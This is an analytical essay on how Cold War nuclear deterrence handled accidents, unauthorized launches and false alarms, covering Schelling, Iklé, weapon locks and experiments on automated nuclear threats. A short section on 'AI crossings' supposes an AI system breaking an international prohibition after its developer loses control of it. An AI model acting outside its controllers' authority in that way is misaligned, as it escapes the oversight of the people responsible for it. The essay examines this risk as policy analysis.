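# How nuclear deterrence doctrine handled accidental and unauthorized use, and what follows for AI

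## Accidental, unauthorized and mistaken nuclear use

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing a nuclear attack by convincing a possible attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept forces able to retaliate and counted on them to deter the other's leaders. A threat of retaliation can influence leaders who are considering an attack, but it does much less to prevent a bomb from falling from a damaged aircraft, an officer from launching without orders, or a faulty chip in a warning computer from causing a false alarm. Strategists relied mainly on locks, procedures, forces that could survive a first strike, and communication with the adversary to guard against those dangers. The same difficulty now arises for artificial intelligence. If states agree to prohibit some uses of AI, a system may still break the prohibition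 without any government having ordered it.

As early as October 1958, Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, wrote a memorandum on the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation and proposed putting locks on the weapons. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, lists the memorandum as a key document in the history of American nuclear safety.

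### Four different events

People use "nuclear accident" loosely, for events that have little in common except that nobody in charge wanted them. Four need separate names:

- An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that results from equipment failure, fire, a crash or human error, and that nobody intended. None has happened. The near-case that writers usually cite is the 1961 bomber crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina.
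- Unauthorized use is the deliberate use of a nuclear weapon by someone without lawful authority to order it. There is no known case of this either; the usual near-case is the Soviet submarine B-59, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.
- A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. There have been many, among them the Soviet satellite warning of 1983 that the duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be false.
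- An accidental war is a war that begins when leaders respond to an accident, an unauthorized act or a false alarm as if it were an attack. The near-case here is the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, which Russian radar operators took for a possible missile.

Three of the four have never occurred, and most of the evidence about them comes from near-misses. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper on how American weapons laboratories assure safety, notes that there has been no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation since the weapons were introduced, but there have been "numerous accidents" and close calls. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war (counting the one nuclear war, in 1945) and declined to rate how near each one came, because experts disagree. Some historians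 think that many incidents came quite close, and at least one thinks that none did.

Evidence about these incidents can be thin, as in the case of the submarine B-59. American ships were dropping depth charges to force it to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Some accounts say that its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied and that a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Baum and colleagues point out that, in other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but the submarine never came near to firing. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, reads Arkhipov's own 1997 account as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the weapon that night, which is well short of showing that he nearly did.

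The vocabulary also varies from writer to writer. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, prefers "inadvertent" conflict, meaning one that begins when a nation misreads an event such as a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction as a sign of nuclear attack or as a provocation. Reiter, in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, also counts four scenarios that American policy has tried to avert, but the fourth is a crisis or incident that escalates through misperception, with or without a technical fault. The definition of accidental war above is narrower. It also treats the war as the result of a government's decision about how to respond to a detonation, a rogue launch or a false alarm. Baum and colleagues similarly do not count an accidental or unauthorized detonation as a nuclear war unless it causes one state to attack another with nuclear weapons.

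### The official definition of an accident

The US Defense Department groups these events differently. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a bulletin from a private research group in Washington, reprints the department's definition of an "accident involving nuclear weapons". Under it, an unexpected event that involves nuclear weapons or parts of them counts as an accident if it leads to at least one of these outcomes:

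- a launch or other use of a nuclear-capable weapon system by US forces, or by allies they support, that happens by accident or without authority and "could create the risk of an outbreak of war"
- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation, or the burning, of a nuclear weapon or radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including jettisoning it from an aircraft
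- public hazard, "actual or implied"

The definition classifies events mainly by their results rather than their causes. The department would call it an "accident" if an officer deliberately fired a missile without orders, just as it would if a bomb burned on the runway. That makes sense for emergency planning. But deterrence depends on who decided what, and in that respect the definition groups very different cases together.

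It also leaves out false alarms. A false radar warning of incoming missiles does not qualify, even if it brings two countries close to war, because it involves no nuclear weapon. The department's list of 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 therefore describes bombers crashing, weapons burning and bombs falling into the sea. In a typical entry, a B-36 bomber was approaching Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico on May 22, 1957, when its bomb fell out and took the bomb bay doors with it. The bomb's conventional explosive detonated and left a crater about 25 feet across and 12 feet deep. A nuclear explosion was impossible because the crew carried the capsule of nuclear material separately, as was standard with some early designs. According to the department, every detonation on the list involved only conventional explosive.

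Some mishaps with real weapons also fell below the threshold for the official list. In 1966 a nuclear warhead separated from a Terrier missile aboard the frigate USS Luce, fell about eight feet and was dented. The department's researchers classed this as a "significant incident" and left it off the list. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), Schlosser, a journalist who has written a history of American nuclear accidents, says that many close calls are missing from the official count, which has stood at 32 since 1980. A low official count is therefore weak evidence that little has gone wrong.

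The US Navy's code words came closer to the distinction that matters for deterrence. In 1978 the Navy reserved NUCFLASH for an accidental or unauthorized incident that involved a possible detonation and could create the risk of nuclear war with the Soviet Union. BROKEN ARROW covered accidents without that risk. The same physical event could fall under either code word, depending on how the Soviet Union might interpret it.

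The clause about unauthorized launches and the risk of war reappears in the Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010), an instruction that also requires commanders to treat every incident with an American weapon as a hostile act until they can show otherwise. This rule is for securing the site, not for retaliating against another country. A newer instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), separates the causes more carefully in four standards: weapons in accidents must not produce a nuclear yield; nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon without proper orders; nobody may arm or launch one inadvertently; and nobody may gain unauthorized physical or digital access that could lead to the loss or launch of a weapon. The department means to meet these standards through design features, safeguards and procedures. The instruction's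 glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility that an event occurs, with no absolute assurance that it won't.

### Deterrence by punishment and its three conditions

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to make the actor suffer for it afterwards. The idea is older than nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence*, a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, traces the word to criminal lawyers, who used it for punishments meant to set an example. The notes contrast deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial, which works by convincing an adversary that an attack won't succeed at an acceptable cost. They credit the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who published it in 1961.

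A threat of punishment can prevent an act only if the act is someone's choice. That person must expect to be punished for acting and spared for holding back, and must be able to hold back.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, reported the common view that deterrence was aimed at "the rational calculator in full control of his faculties and his forces". He wanted to correct this view, since he held that decisions cause wars and accidents only trigger decisions. The phrase is still a good guide to the limits of a plain threat of retaliation.

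An accidental detonation fails the first condition because nobody chooses it, so there is no decision for the threat to influence. A threat might still make people more careful when they decide how much to spend on safety or how often to fly armed bombers. But it would then have to deter carelessness, and officials who skip a precaution usually believe that nothing will go wrong, so they have little expectation of a penalty.

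Unauthorized use is a harder case because someone does choose it, but the threat of nuclear retaliation is aimed at that person's government. The government expects the penalty and wants to avoid it, but if it has lost control of the officer with the weapon, it cannot prevent the launch, and the third condition fails. The officer can hold back, but he may not expect a penalty that he cares about, in which case the second condition fails. *Red Alert*, a novel that Schelling admired, gives an extreme example, in which an American general who believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable contrives to commit his country to striking first. The prospect of Soviet retaliation does not deter him, and it even helps his scheme by giving his own government a reason to follow through. A state can threaten its officers with court-martial, which presumably deters some of them, but that threat is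 domestic and is not part of deterrence between nuclear powers.

The first condition fails again with a false alarm. In 1980 a faulty computer chip gave NORAD, the North American air defense command, indications of incoming missiles. The year before, someone had inadvertently run a training tape on its warning computers, with a similar result. Barrett lists both among the well-known cases. Nobody decided to raise a false alarm in either case.

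Accidental war comes closest to ordinary deterrence because leaders choose whether to launch. The second condition, that holding back would spare them retaliation, fails when they are convinced that missiles are already in the air, because they then expect to be hit whatever they do. A leader who doubts the warning still has a strong reason to wait, since launching on a false alarm would provoke a real attack. Accidental war is therefore the only one of the four events in which the threat of retaliation keeps some force, and how much depends on how far leaders trust their warning systems and how long they can wait.

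### The always/never problem

If threats can't prevent accidental, unauthorized or mistaken use, engineers and commanders have to. They face what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem: nuclear weapons must always work when their use is properly ordered and never work otherwise.

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explained the "always" and the "never" to the US Senate. The "always" supports deterrence, because an adversary who believed a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable would have a powerful incentive to strike first, and early in a crisis. The "never" is there because even one detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilization. Measures that serve one can weaken the other. Giving lower-ranking commanders advance authority to fire makes it harder for an enemy to paralyze the arsenal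 by killing the president, but it also lets more people make the decision, including someone confused in the middle of a battle. Locks and checks help weapons fail safe, staying inert when nobody has properly ordered their use, but they can also keep a weapon inert after a valid order, which Feaver calls failing "impotent".

Tighter control can also be self-defeating. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find work-arounds to do their jobs. The superiors may not know about these work-arounds or fully understand them.

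Keeping nuclear weapons ready for use can make accidents more likely. For years the US Strategic Air Command kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them, but this meant that a bomber could crash with nuclear weapons aboard. According to a Defense Department account reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, this airborne alert ended in 1968 because of accidents, particularly those at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, which had scattered nuclear material widely. The account also cites the rising cost and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack.

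There was also a safety argument for keeping bombers in the air. Schelling distinguished accident-prone systems from accidental-war-prone ones, and used airborne alert as his example. Even if airborne alert leads to more crashes, and so a higher chance of a damaged bomb, it may lower the chance of a mistaken war. A country with part of its force safely in the air is under less pressure to act at once on an ambiguous warning.

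Keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes has a less favorable balance of benefit and risk. High alert probably strengthens deterrence, as Baum and colleagues note, but it raises the probability of an accidental launch. This trade-off is sharpest in launch on warning, a plan to fire missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. The plan helps ensure that a surprise attack can always be answered, but never launching by mistake then depends on the accuracy of radars and satellites.

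States settle this trade-off differently. Narang (2020), writing about the command systems of regional nuclear powers, uses "positive control" for the ability to use nuclear weapons when leaders want to and "negative control" for the ability to prevent their use at any other time. He warns that some of these states may shift the balance between the two during a crisis, which would affect the risk of unauthorized and inadvertent use when tension is highest.

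Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied American nuclear accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), concluded that the armed forces had been "asked to do the impossible". He judged that they did the job less well than the public knew and better than anyone should have expected. Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Feaver, too, thinks no single best solution exists and governments have to keep managing the problem as technology and adversaries change.

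### AI crossings

An AI crossing is an event in which an AI system does something that an international prohibition forbids, whether or not any government intended it. A crossing can result from a state's order, a fault, a theft or a developer's loss of control over the system.

When a government gave the order, the three conditions for deterrence by punishment can hold much as they do for a deliberate nuclear attack. It is harder to say what the nuclear record implies when no government gave the order. Threatening states with punishment might still make them more careful, or it might give them a reason to hide what happened. If such threats prevent little, states would need AI equivalents of the locks, procedures, survivable forces and communication that nuclear powers relied on, and it is far from obvious that each of these has one.

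## What a threat of punishment can and cannot prevent

Fred Iklé proposed locks on nuclear weapons in a 1958 memorandum, and later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and served as Ronald Reagan's undersecretary of defense for policy. In *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, Iklé (2005) accepted that deterrence can ward off deliberate attacks but wrote that "it cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman". He thought providence had also contributed to the long run of years without a nuclear attack. He gave the false alarm of 1980 as an example, and warned that equally serious incidents might still be secret.

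Iklé had been making this argument since at least 1973, when he published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, quotes it at length in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011). In the essay, Iklé discusses a 1955 speech in which Winston Churchill explained mutual deterrence and admitted that it did not cover lunatics, or dictators in the mood of Hitler in his last dugout. "This is a blank," Churchill said. Iklé accused his fellow strategists of ignoring this gap. He added that nobody could predict that the fatal accident or unauthorized act would never happen.

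Thomas Schelling seems to hold the opposite view. He argued in "Meteors, Mischief, and War" that decisions rather than accidents cause wars, so deterrence applies to accidental war just as it does to premeditated war. He thought accidental war was better seen as *the* deterrence problem than as a separate one.

Iklé and Schelling disagreed less than it appears, because they were writing about different stages of the same sequence of events. Iklé was right that no threat can stop a chip from failing. Schelling was interested in how a leader who sees the result on a screen decides whether to treat it as an attack. One of his examples was *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's novel about the aftermath of a nuclear war, in which Albania bombs Naples, somebody unknown bombs Tel Aviv, the British and Americans make gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. At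 several points somebody has only a few minutes and poor information to decide whom to hit, and a government can act in advance to influence those decisions.

### A leader facing an alarm

Schelling made his argument about these decisions in prose. A small calculation illustrates it, with arbitrary numbers.

Suppose that a warning center reports incoming missiles, and a leader must either launch now or wait for better evidence. Let q be the chance that the attack is real, W the loss from starting a war by mistake, and D the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Launching costs the leader W if the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − q. Waiting costs him D if the alarm is true, which has probability q. Waiting is therefore better when qD is less than (1 − q)W, or in other words when

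q/(1 − q) < W/D

If W is 100 and D is 50, waiting is better as long as q is below about 0.67. Lowering D to 5 raises that threshold to about 0.95, so the leader can wait even when his own staff believe the alarm is almost certainly real.

Schelling (1980), in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives essentially this rule. The footnote compares the odds of an attack with the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), then an economist at RAND, used the same idea in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He defined the Soviet "critical risk" as the probability of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. In the notation used here, that probability is W/(W + D).

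The threat of punishment raises W, the cost to a leader of a mistaken war. If the adversary could do little in return, W might be only 20 instead of 100, and with D at 50 the leader would launch once q passed 0.29 rather than 0.67. So the prospect of retaliation makes a leader much more patient with an ambiguous alarm, though it does nothing to prevent the alarm. It has no such effect on Churchill's dictator, who no longer cares whether his country survives. His W is close to zero, so he would launch at almost any value of q. Iklé's madman is therefore a problem at both links of the chain, and Schelling's argument offers no remedy for a madman at the top.

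D depends mostly on the forces the two sides have built. A leader whose missiles would survive an attack loses little by waiting, but he may lose nearly everything if the adversary has enough accurate missiles to destroy his on the ground. With W still at 100, a D of 200 lowers the threshold to 0.33.

Much of what makes an enemy afraid to attack therefore also makes him afraid to hold back, as Schelling acknowledged. Ellsberg analyzed a contemporary proposal to place intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would hardly change what the Soviet Union suffered in a war that it started. If the United States fired them first, they would do great damage. They would therefore add a little to the Soviet leaders' W and a lot to their D. If W rose from 100 to 105 while D rose from 50 to 150, the threshold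 would drop from 0.67 to 0.41. The missiles would make Soviet leaders readier to launch on an ambiguous warning, although a planner who looked only at the extra retaliation would count them as an improvement.

Ellsberg preferred submarines, airborne bombers, and hardened or mobile missiles because they are hard to destroy and, in his view, do not greatly improve the ability to strike first. They make a Soviet first strike less rewarding, which raises W and lowers D. If striking first were no better for the Soviet Union than being struck, its leaders would prefer to wait even if they were certain that an attack was coming.

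He also thought the threat might help prevent accidents. The worse a nuclear war looked to Soviet leaders compared with waiting, he suggested, the more care they would take to avoid accidents, false alarms and unauthorized actions. That is plausible, but he gave no evidence for it. Later proposals to penalize careless states rest on a similar hope.

### Fear of the other side's fear

The calculation so far takes q as given, but q depends partly on what the other side is thinking. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written at RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow as each side came to fear the other's fear. The chapter of the same title in *The Strategy of Conflict* begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

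In Schelling's simplest model, each side has some known probability of attacking when it should not, either through irrationality or because somebody sends off the attacking force by mistake. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if the other side surprises it, and 0 if both attack. With these payoffs, a side does better to attack once the other's chance of attacking exceeds 0.5. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, both still choose to hold back, and their worries about each other's worries do not make an attack more likely. If one side's chance rises to 80 percent, the other has to strike in self-defense, and the first, expecting this, strikes as well. Fear does not build gradually in this model, but it did when Schelling replaced calculation with nervousness, so that each person became more likely to shoot as the other grew more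 frightened.

No real nuclear force has anywhere near a 50 percent chance of launching by mistake. If the model is roughly right, a low accident rate would not push calm, well-informed leaders into war unless striking first brought an overwhelming advantage. But leaders in a crisis may be neither calm nor well informed. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that VRYAN's operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggressiveness. The program contributed to a Soviet war scare in 1983, when a NATO exercise led the Soviet Union to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces.

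Schelling concluded from the model that a state can gain by making itself less able to surprise its enemy, provided the enemy can see this, or by paying to improve the enemy's alert system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### Survivability before faster warning

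A country can keep a surprise attack from disarming it in two ways. It can try to prevent surprise, using radar, infrared satellites and sensors that detect nuclear explosions on its territory, so that its missiles and bombers leave before enemy warheads land. Or it can accept that it may be surprised and build forces that can survive an attack. Schelling noted that both approaches strengthen deterrence and that they compete for the same money. The main difference is that a country with the second kind of force can wait when an alarm sounds, because its weapons don't have to leave before the warheads land.

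A country that relies on warning has a high D at every alarm, because its forces survive only if they leave in time. Its leader can launch and risk starting a war over nothing, or wait and risk losing the means to retaliate. More accurate sensors give him a better estimate of q, but his forces are just as vulnerable and he still has only minutes. Schelling also doubted that anyone could count on the leader, who might prove "too indecisive, or too wise" to act at a computer's speed. Survivable forces reduce D and so give the leader time. They also reassure the other side's leaders, who know that he can wait and so have less reason to fear a hasty launch. Schelling called this "double security".

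Iklé agreed with him on this point. His 1973 essay proposed giving up the options for prompt nuclear retaliation, because the insistence on speed leaves too little time for double-checking and "denies opportunities for correction". Iklé also wanted missile defenses, and arms controllers usually disagree with him about those. A working defense could lower D for the country that owns it, since fewer missiles would get through while its leader waited. But it might raise D for the adversary, who would worry that the few missiles he had left after a first strike could not get past it. So whether missile defense makes accidental war less likely depends on which leader is facing the alarm.

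The same reasoning explains why Schelling could tolerate bombers on airborne alert even if they crashed more often. The risk of accidental war is roughly the number of frightening incidents multiplied by the chance that a leader responds to one by launching. Suppose a force on the ground has two such incidents in a decade, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, and a force in the air has four, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The airborne force would have twice as many incidents but one fifth the risk of war.

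Nobody knows the real numbers, and Schelling only assumed for the sake of argument that airborne alert was more prone to accidents. Critics also called airborne alert provocative, since the Soviet Union might mistake the bombers for an attack. Schelling answered that the most likely American motive for attacking would be fear of a Soviet attack, so Americans who felt secure would be less likely to attack too soon, and Soviet leaders could worry a little less too. His comparison leaves out the harm that an accident does by itself, since a hydrogen bomb exploding over Spain would have been a catastrophe even if it had not alarmed Moscow.

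Schelling also doubted that disarmament was the obvious cure for accidental war. Cutting weapons removes some chances for an accident, but if the cuts leave a country unsure that it could retaliate, they make both its leaders and its adversary's leaders jumpier. Reliable communications and command procedures also cost money, so a smaller budget can mean less protection against "malfunction, confusion, and mischief".

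### Less punishment after an accident

Schelling also looked for ways to influence decisions after something had gone wrong. A government could tell its adversary that there had been an accident and ask it to sit still "until the dust settles". This is meant to lower q directly, by sparing the adversary from having to guess what had happened or how the other side was interpreting it.

A harder problem arises when both sides are already on high alert. Each can deter the other while the alert lasts, but whichever stands down first is exposed. The alert also makes accidents and false alarms more likely, and makes leaders more likely to take them as signs of an attack. Schelling wanted governments to work out in advance how to stand down together. He also suggested keeping observers ready for a country to invite in during an emergency, so they could see that it was not preparing an attack. A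 government that would never accept such inspection in normal times might accept it for a few days if its adversary did the same.

He then turned to how a country should fight an accidental war, and argued for less punishment. If one or both sides know that the war began by mistake, he wrote, they should care less about revenge than about limiting the consequences, "regardless of whose error it was". A country with surviving weapons could threaten further damage to end the war, but if it destroyed everything at once, it would have nothing left to bargain with.

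Schelling saw that a measured response could weaken deterrence of planned attacks, because an enemy who expects one may think that starting a war is less dangerous. But he thought the same expectation would make unplanned attacks less likely. After an accident, it gives the enemy more reason to wait, whereas an enemy who expects instant and total retaliation for anything that looks like an opening move has good reason to strike first.

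### The threat that leaves something to chance

In the same year, Schelling also described how a state can use the danger he wanted to reduce. A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe when both countries can retaliate, because carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed a different kind, which he named the threat that leaves something to chance, in which war *may* follow and the final decision "is not altogether under the threatener's control".

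An inadvertent nuclear war can start from an accident, a third party's actions, a misunderstanding or a flaw in how a government makes decisions. If Soviet leaders notice that American forces go on alert whenever they act aggressively, and that this raises the danger of such a war, they may hold back even if they are sure that the United States would never choose to start a nuclear war over the matter at hand. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to start a war deliberately, because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to start a suicidal war. It may exist whether or not the United States intends it. Getting away with one act of aggression does not prove that there was no risk.

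Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate use of this risk. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm. Someone roped to an adversary on that slope does not have to threaten to jump, because either of them might slip. The purest form of the threat would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong combination comes up. The owner tells the adversary that the box will stop only if the adversary complies.

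Such a threat has to start with a small risk, because the danger begins before the adversary has had time to give in. It also cannot go on for long. Schelling gives the example of a 1 percent risk of disaster for each week of defiance. That adds up to nearly 10 percent over ten weeks and about 41 percent over a year.

Schelling believed that governments already behaved somewhat like this. He thought that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 had worked because it was risky. His view is hard to test, because a government that backs down rarely explains which danger it feared.

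### Experiments on automated threats

If a nuclear threat is less convincing because a person would have to carry it out, a state might hand the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union partly automated the decision with Dead Hand, a system that would have passed launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected a nuclear explosion and the leadership went silent. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two political scientists, compare automating a threat to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. They ran survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a threat more persuasive.

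In the survey's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Every respondent first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Putin then explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

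The first experiment, in September 2023, included 800 members of the public. Making the threat explicit had a large effect whether or not it was automated. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. When a machine would decide instead of Putin, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the share who strongly opposed crossing the line was 20 percent instead of 10.9 percent. They also put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, if NATO did not cross the line, about 13 points higher.

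That version included an explicit statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its extra effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

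In October 2024 they gave the second version to 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both explicit threats in random order:

| | Vague threat | Explicit, not automated | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

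The politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the other explicit threat, even though they did not find it significantly more credible or significantly more likely to cause an accident. This is odd because the theory holds that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

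This is modest evidence that a state could gain by automating a nuclear threat. The scenario was hypothetical, and the politicians, whose views matter most, responded least. Schwartz and Horowitz also told every respondent that the system was definitely switched on. A real adversary might doubt that, and they accept that such doubt could weaken the threat. To Russia's disadvantage, the explicit threats also made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state build such a system.

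### Reducing the risk while trading on it

Schelling wanted states to make accidental war less likely, but he also described how they could benefit from the fear of it. Whether a state can do both depends on whether it can tie the risk to its adversary's behavior.

In another of Schelling's models, a state makes a demand backed by a threat of war. If the adversary complies, the state gains 1 and the adversary gets 0. If the adversary defies the demand and no war follows, the adversary gains 1 and the state gets 0. If war follows, the adversary loses X and the state loses Y. Let π be the chance that defiance leads to war. The adversary does better by complying when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). But the threat may also go off by accident when the adversary has complied, like a watchdog that bites passersby. Schelling set the chance of this at aπ, where a measures how indiscriminate the threat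 is. The threat is then worth making only if π is less than 1/(a(1 + Y)).

Suppose each side would lose 99 in a war. The risk of war after defiance then has to be just over 1 percent. If a is 0.1, the risk is still about 0.1 percent when the adversary complies, and the threat is worth about 0.9 to the state on average. If a is 1, war is as likely after compliance as after defiance, and the threat is worth nothing.

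A state that wants to coerce others through risk should still want its weapons to be safe. It gains only from danger that rises when the adversary defies it and falls when the adversary complies. Putting troops in an adversary's path creates roughly that kind of danger, because the adversary can lower it by stopping. Faulty sensors, bomber fires and disturbed officers are of little use as threats, since they can cause a disaster whatever the adversary does. Locks and careful procedures reduce the danger from such failures, and a state can adopt them without giving up brinkmanship.

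In practice the separation is never complete. Schelling expected the probability of inadvertent war to rise in a crisis for "both human and mechanical reasons", which is part of what makes the threat frightening. A contributor to a policy roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum for security studies, observes that the whole strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If weapons and warning systems became thoroughly reliable, that possibility would have to come from somewhere else. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, look for it in how leaders differ in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. On their account, a state that put better locks on its weapons would lose little leverage, because the unpredictability comes mainly from leaders rather than hardware.

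Frightening an adversary can also backfire. Brinkmanship is meant to make him think that war might come, but if he starts to think that an attack is already on its way, and he would lose a great deal by waiting, he may strike instead of backing down. The tactic is therefore least dangerous between countries whose forces could survive a first strike. Even between such countries, a government that publicizes how well it controls its weapons reassures others but gives up some of the fear it could have used.

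Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, an article in the *New Left Review*, objected that deterrence theory simply accepts a constant risk of catastrophe. That objection applies most strongly to states that deliberately maintain the risk. An automated launch system would be an especially bad way to do this, since a sensor error could trigger it while the adversary was fully complying. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command and control, but Schwartz and Horowitz do not list Russia among the states that have done so.

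## Locks on the weapons: permissive action links

Until the mid-1950s, the United States guarded against accidents and unauthorized use mainly by keeping its bombs in pieces. The fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that produces the nuclear explosion, sat in a removable capsule. In one early model, the crew inserted the capsule in the bomb bay after takeoff, which took about half an hour. In peacetime, civilians from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built the weapons, kept the capsules, so an officer who wanted to use a bomb without permission would first have had to get one from them. William Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, calls this control "absolute, not probabilistic" against everything except deliberate human action. He spent much of his career on weapon safety at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory responsible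 for the electrical systems of American nuclear weapons.

Designers then began sealing the fissile material inside its shell of high explosive at the factory. These sealed-pit weapons made better use of scarce material, needed little maintenance and could be ready within minutes, which mattered more as Soviet forces improved and the expected warning time shrank. But every weapon on alert was now a complete nuclear bomb. Engineers could no longer rule out a nuclear explosion in an accident, so they had to make one very improbable. According to Stevens, the Defense Department's limits on that probability ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 for the earliest sealed-pit weapons, and the accepted threshold later became 1 in a million per exposure. He thought nobody could put a meaningful number on the likelihood of unauthorized use, because it depends on who makes the attempt.

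### Weapons in allied hands

Besides locks, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed more use of environmental sensors, which keep a weapon from firing until it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery. Iklé later recalled, in a passage that appears in the Isegoria blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

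Officials worried most about the weapons in Europe. The United States had begun to station bombs and warheads with its NATO allies, who supplied aircraft, missiles and crews while American soldiers kept legal custody of the weapons. At the end of 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and came home alarmed. They had seen allied fighters ready to take off with American bombs, sometimes with only one American sentry keeping custody of them.

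John F. Kennedy became president a few weeks later. According to the National Security Archive, he wondered whether these arrangements "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. The United States had already sent about 500 warheads. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic might try to fire one. The Italian government wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory.

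On August 31, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara received a request for a task force under General Earle Partridge to urgently review the control of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), but he recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not focused on the weapons' security and that the Defense Department should look again.

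### Sandia's case for a code

Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (October 1961) set out the technical case for a lock. It sorted the dangers into four groups: parts that fail on their own, parts that fail because of fire, shock or stray signals, human mistakes, and deliberate unauthorized acts. It considered spontaneous failure extremely unlikely compared with the rest. It expressed more concern about human behavior, which it called "the least understood major factor" in nuclear safety.

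They could imagine several ways someone might deliberately detonate a weapon without authorization. A crew might act on faulty local intelligence, or mistake a nearby nuclear accident for an attack. A saboteur or a psychotic person might get hold of a weapon, or allied forces might take over the weapons stationed with them. In the first two cases, the crew would think it was doing its duty, unlike the mad officer people usually imagine.

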